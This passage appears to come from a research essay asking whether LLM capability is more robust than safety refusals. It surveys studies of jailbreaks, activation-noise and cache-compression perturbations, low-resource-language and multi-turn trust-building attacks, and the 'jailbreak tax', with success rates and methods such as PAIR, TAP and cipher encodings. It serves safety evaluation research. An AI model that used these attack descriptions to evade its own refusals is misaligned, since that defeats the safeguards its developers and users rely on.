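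Very strong noise can break almost any refusal. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to one layer at a time, scaled to match the spread of that layer's own activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, 96 of 100 harmful requests got through when noise was added to at least one of the layers tried. At the single most vulnerable layer, 41% got through. The 96% counts a request if any of about thirty attempts succeeded, so the comparable figure for algebra would be the share of problems the model gets wrong on at least one such attempt. With noise that strong, that share could well be high.

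### Other languages and longer conversations

People can also disturb a model without touching its internals by writing in a less-used language. Jailbreakers do this deliberately, but Zulu speakers may do it just by using their own language. Translating the same algebra problems and harmful requests into such a language would test capability and safety under the same disturbance. A drop in refusals would be hard to interpret, however, because a model that only partly understands a request may not notice that it is harmful. To rule out poor comprehension, testers could ask the model to translate each item back into English and keep only those it translates correctly. If it still solved the algebra problems but no longer refused the harmful requests, the loss would be specific to safety. Testing harmless requests in the same language would show whether the model had become more or less willing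 to answer requests in general.

Long conversations are another ordinary change, and they matter for cache compression because the cache grows with every token. Xu and colleagues put between 512 and 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text in front of 100 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost between 1.5% and 13.8% of its refusals, with no steady trend as the text got longer. Qwen2.5-7B lost over 90% at every length. Because they measured a new baseline at each length, these figures show the effect of rounding but not any effect of length itself on refusals. They could measure the effect of length by comparing each uncompressed model's refusals with and without the extra text, and do the same for its answers to algebra problems.

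They also tried multi-turn conversations in which the user builds trust, changes the subject or asks for role-play. When compressed to 4 bits, Qwen lost 75% of its refusals and Mistral lost none. But these conversations are attacks, and the comparison is again between compressed and uncompressed models. The persuasion test described earlier covered both safety and capability over several turns, but its simulated user argued for a wrong answer throughout. An accidental version would fill the same turns with unrelated small talk and then ask questions that test safety and capability.

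## What capability remains when safety fails

A jailbroken chatbot still writes fluent and often well-informed text, including about subjects its developers trained it to refuse. Many people conclude that capability is more robust than safety, since the attack defeated the model's refusals and left its competence intact. That conclusion depends on how competent a jailbroken model is, and on whether an attack designed to defeat refusals also tests competence.

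### Compliance without useful answers

Some early jailbreaks got models to comply but produced little useful content. One team had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Many graders at the time counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success.

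The StrongREJECT grader, which they built to replace such graders, calculates

score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A rambling answer therefore scores about as low as a refusal. But a middling score could mean that the model was reluctant or that it was confused. To measure ability alone, the team put 171 harmless MMLU questions through 37 jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. It also sent jailbroken harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained it not to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that worked best on the refusals of ordinary models tended to do the most damage to the quality of the answers.

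### Refusals installed on harmless questions

Few people can tell whether a model's instructions for making a bomb would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse questions that have known answers. They did it in three ways:

- They told Llama 3.1 models, in the standing instructions that precede a conversation, not to answer questions about biology or mathematics.
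- They trained two of those models on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 examples of questions paired with refusals.
- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, keeping the numbers the same, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse.

Most of the models then refused reliably. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the GSM8K questions when instructed to and 95.5% when trained to, and Claude refused 92.8% of the reworded questions. In a check on the smallest Llama model, accuracy on other subjects hardly changed.

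The team ran eight attacks on five benchmarks and measured what it called the jailbreak tax:

tax = (base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / base accuracy.

Base accuracy is the original model's score, before it was trained to refuse. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered under attack. If a model originally gets 90% right, and an attack makes it answer half the questions and get 72% of those right, the tax is 20%. Leaving out refusals keeps the tax separate from the attack's success rate, but the two accuracies then cover different questions. If an attack works mainly on easy questions, the measured tax will understate the loss of accuracy. This could matter for one of the attacks with the lowest tax, which succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one experiment.

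The attacks removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy. On GSM8K, the rewriting attack PAIR removed 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy, so a model that normally gets 94% of these problems right got about 8% right. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and attacks with similar success rates often reduced it by very different amounts. Harder problems did not clearly increase the loss. When the team told the model to ignore the instruction to refuse, accuracy returned to its original level, so the model still had the ability and the attacks caused the loss.

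PAIR's result may be somewhat exaggerated. The team told the model that rewrote the prompts to change only the text around the question, but it was a small model and may have changed the question too. Souly and colleagues had rated PAIR one of the two most effective attacks they tried, but their grader gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a wrong answer can score well.

The Claude result seems to support much more strongly the idea that capability is more robust than safety. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, each removed nearly all the refusals, getting answers to over 99% of the reworded problems, while no attack reduced accuracy by more than 26%. Some of that loss may be chance, because the test included only problems whose harmless versions Claude had solved once, and Claude would probably miss a few of those on a second try.

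Training a model to refuse questions on harmless topics would also make a matched test easier to design. Experimenters could grade responses with an answer key, use the same questions to test refusal or capability, and control how much refusal training the model gets. They could train one copy of a model to refuse mathematics and answer biology, and another to do the reverse, then apply the same disturbance to both and count lost refusals and lost correct answers. Averaging over the two copies would remove most of the effect of differences between the subjects.

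A sentence of instructions or 9,000 examples is far less training than a model gets in mathematics, so it would not be surprising if the refusals failed first. Experimenters could test this explanation by varying the amount of refusal training and checking whether the gap in robustness between refusals and mathematics closed.

### Newer models lose less

Anthropic researchers repeated the measurement on stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 attacks, 19 of which encode the text in some way, on harmless multiple-choice questions. They used five benchmarks, mostly on biology, and five Claude models. For every combination of attack, benchmark and model, they tried ten prompting strategies, such as telling the model to reason at length, and kept the best score. They did the same for the questions without an attack.

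The average relative loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, accuracy without and with attack | Share lost | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, without and with attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
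| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA work) | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |

Opus lost only 3.5% on average on four of the five benchmarks. The contrast with Haiku is even sharper after allowing for guessing, which earns 25% on GPQA. On GPQA, Haiku lost nearly two thirds of its margin over guessing, while Opus lost less than a tenth.

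CloningScenarios shows the opposite pattern. Opus lost a smaller share of its score than Haiku, but it lost more percentage points, and its drop in log-odds was over three times as large (2.47 against 0.72). The published scores are consistent with a test of only 33 questions, so the 97.0% baseline, which came from the best of ten prompting attempts, probably means one wrong answer. I wouldn't put much weight on one benchmark of that size, but it shows that a strong model can still lose substantial capability.

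Much of the difference between the models seems to come from whether they can read the encoded questions. In a sample of GPQA transcripts, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku could not. For attacks that don't encode anything, losses fell to single digits from Sonnet 4 onward. Accuracy is calculated over all questions, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If the models refused some of the encoded questions, as Opus 4.6 did with scrambled mathematics problems, those refusals would appear as lost capability.

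The tax was larger on reasoning than on recall. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Without an attack, reasoning before answering raises accuracy by about 25 points on GPQA Diamond and about one point on WMDP Bio. Decoding an odd prompt may use up some of the effort that a hard problem needs. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they regard the pattern as suggestive because there are only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

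Nikolić and colleagues had found that greater capability did not reduce the tax, which was about the same for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as for the versions with 70 and 8 billion. The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. The attacks with the highest tax in Nikolić and colleagues' study used a second model to rewrite the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues included none of that kind. More capable models may be better at decoding but just as easily distracted by a long, manipulative story. Running the rewriting attacks on the newer Claude models would test this.

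The strongest attack in the Anthropic study cost Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only about 2% of its accuracy.

Agents lost far more capability in a preliminary test. A version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals carried out 30 open-ended biology tasks under each of nine attacks. Its average score fell by 40% from a baseline of 58.6%, compared with about 11% for the ordinary Opus 4.6 on the five benchmarks. Losses from individual attacks ranged from 2% to 76%. The encoded attacks required the agent to keep all its work encoded, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the attack. Adapting the attacks properly to agents might reduce the loss, or might increase it if the agent encoded all its work. AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of harmful agent tasks, had found little loss, but with only one jailbreak.

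These averages measure how well a model answers a question wrapped in an attack, whether or not that attack would have worked on a harmful question. The word "jailbroken" tends to hide this. The benchmark questions were harmless, so in most cases the attack had no refusal to overcome, and most of the 28 attacks no longer get past Anthropic's current filters.

### Attackers want the model to stay competent

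Someone who jailbreaks a model to get a chemical recipe wants a recipe that works, and will drop any method that garbles it. So when a model remains capable after a jailbreak, that doesn't show that its capability is more robust than its safety.

Anthropic's jailbreaking contests reward attacks that leave the model capable. In the bug bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions, and a universal jailbreak counted only if it got detailed answers to all ten. In a later public demonstration, an automated grader checked whether each response matched enough of the details in one from a model without safeguards, so an attack that made the model much less capable would have failed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applied much the same standard to over 1,700 hours of later testing.

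Of the 28 attacks that Zhu and colleagues used, 15 came from Anthropic's bug bounty program. People who are paid for detailed answers will mostly work on attacks that leave the model able to give them. This incentive did not filter the attacks perfectly, since no participant in the 2025 bounty won with a universal jailbreak, and several of the submitted ciphers greatly reduced the accuracy of even strong models. PAIR, as Nikolić and colleagues ran it, did not reward detailed answers. Its judge checked whether the model had complied, and PAIR was among the attacks that reduced capability most. This is the pattern to expect if the incentive affects which attacks are found, though a couple of attacks can't establish that it does.

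Keeping the best of ten prompting strategies adds another round of selection, which raised the attacked scores by several points for most jailbreaks compared with using a single strategy. This makes sense for estimating risk, because a serious attacker would also try several. But it makes the robustness comparison uneven, because nobody tried ten ways of prompting the model to keep refusing.

The missing control is an attack that aims at wrong answers, with a count of how many refusals survive it.

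| What the attacker wants | Effect on refusals | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer | Attack success rate | Jailbreak tax |
| A wrong answer | Hardly ever measured | Share of correct answers lost |

The usual argument compares the two cells in the top row, which are the damage an attacker intended and the damage the attacker was trying to avoid. The bottom row, where attacks target capability, would probably give the opposite impression. When *MSCR* replaced words in mathematics problems until models got them wrong, nobody checked whether the same models would now explain how to make a nerve agent, and there is little reason to expect that they would. It would be wrong to conclude from this that refusals are more robust, and the argument from jailbreaks has the same flaw.

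A fair comparison would set the attack success rate beside the share of correct answers lost to an attack on correctness. It would also set the jailbreak tax beside the share of refusals lost to the attack on correctness. To measure lost refusals, testers could search for text that makes a model fail as many algebra problems as possible, then attach it to harmful requests that the model reliably refuses. They should count only clear refusals, not every response that lacks a harmful answer. They should also allow the same choice of ten prompting strategies, this time keeping the one that preserves the most refusals.

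No such experiment seems to exist, but accidental damage can make competence fail while refusals hold. For example, rounding Qwen2.5-7B's cache to 8 bits spoiled many of its formatting answers but almost none of its refusals. Refusals can also fail while competence holds.

### What this means for risk

The dangerous case in the two-axis picture of robustness is a model that stops refusing harmful requests but stays competent. The jailbreak studies show that this can happen, but it doesn't always. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of altering models that made them about equally compliant with harmful requests. Two left accuracy on GSM8K close to the original, while the third cut it from 71.3% to 9.1% in one model and from 84.6% to 0.7% in another.

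An attacker needs a model that answers the question and gets it right, so neither the attack success rate nor the tax alone is enough to estimate the danger. Multiplying the success rate by the accuracy of the resulting answers gives the share of questions the attacker gets answered correctly. Suppose one attack gets answers to 90% of questions but only 20% of the answers are right, while another gets answers to 30% and 90% of those answers are right. The first yields correct answers to 18% of the questions and the second to 27%, even though the second succeeds only a third as often.

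Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe enough to release. This seems right even if jailbreaks always reduce capability somewhat. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking averaged 87.3% on GPQA Diamond under attack, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 83.3% without an attack. A new model that loses a modest amount of capability when jailbroken can still give an attacker more help than the previous year's model would have given an honest user.

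How much the remaining capability matters depends on the subject. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehavior while others unblock a wide range of harmful outputs, and that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe the difference. Even a jailbreak that halves a model's skill at designing pathogens could leave it skilled enough to be dangerous.
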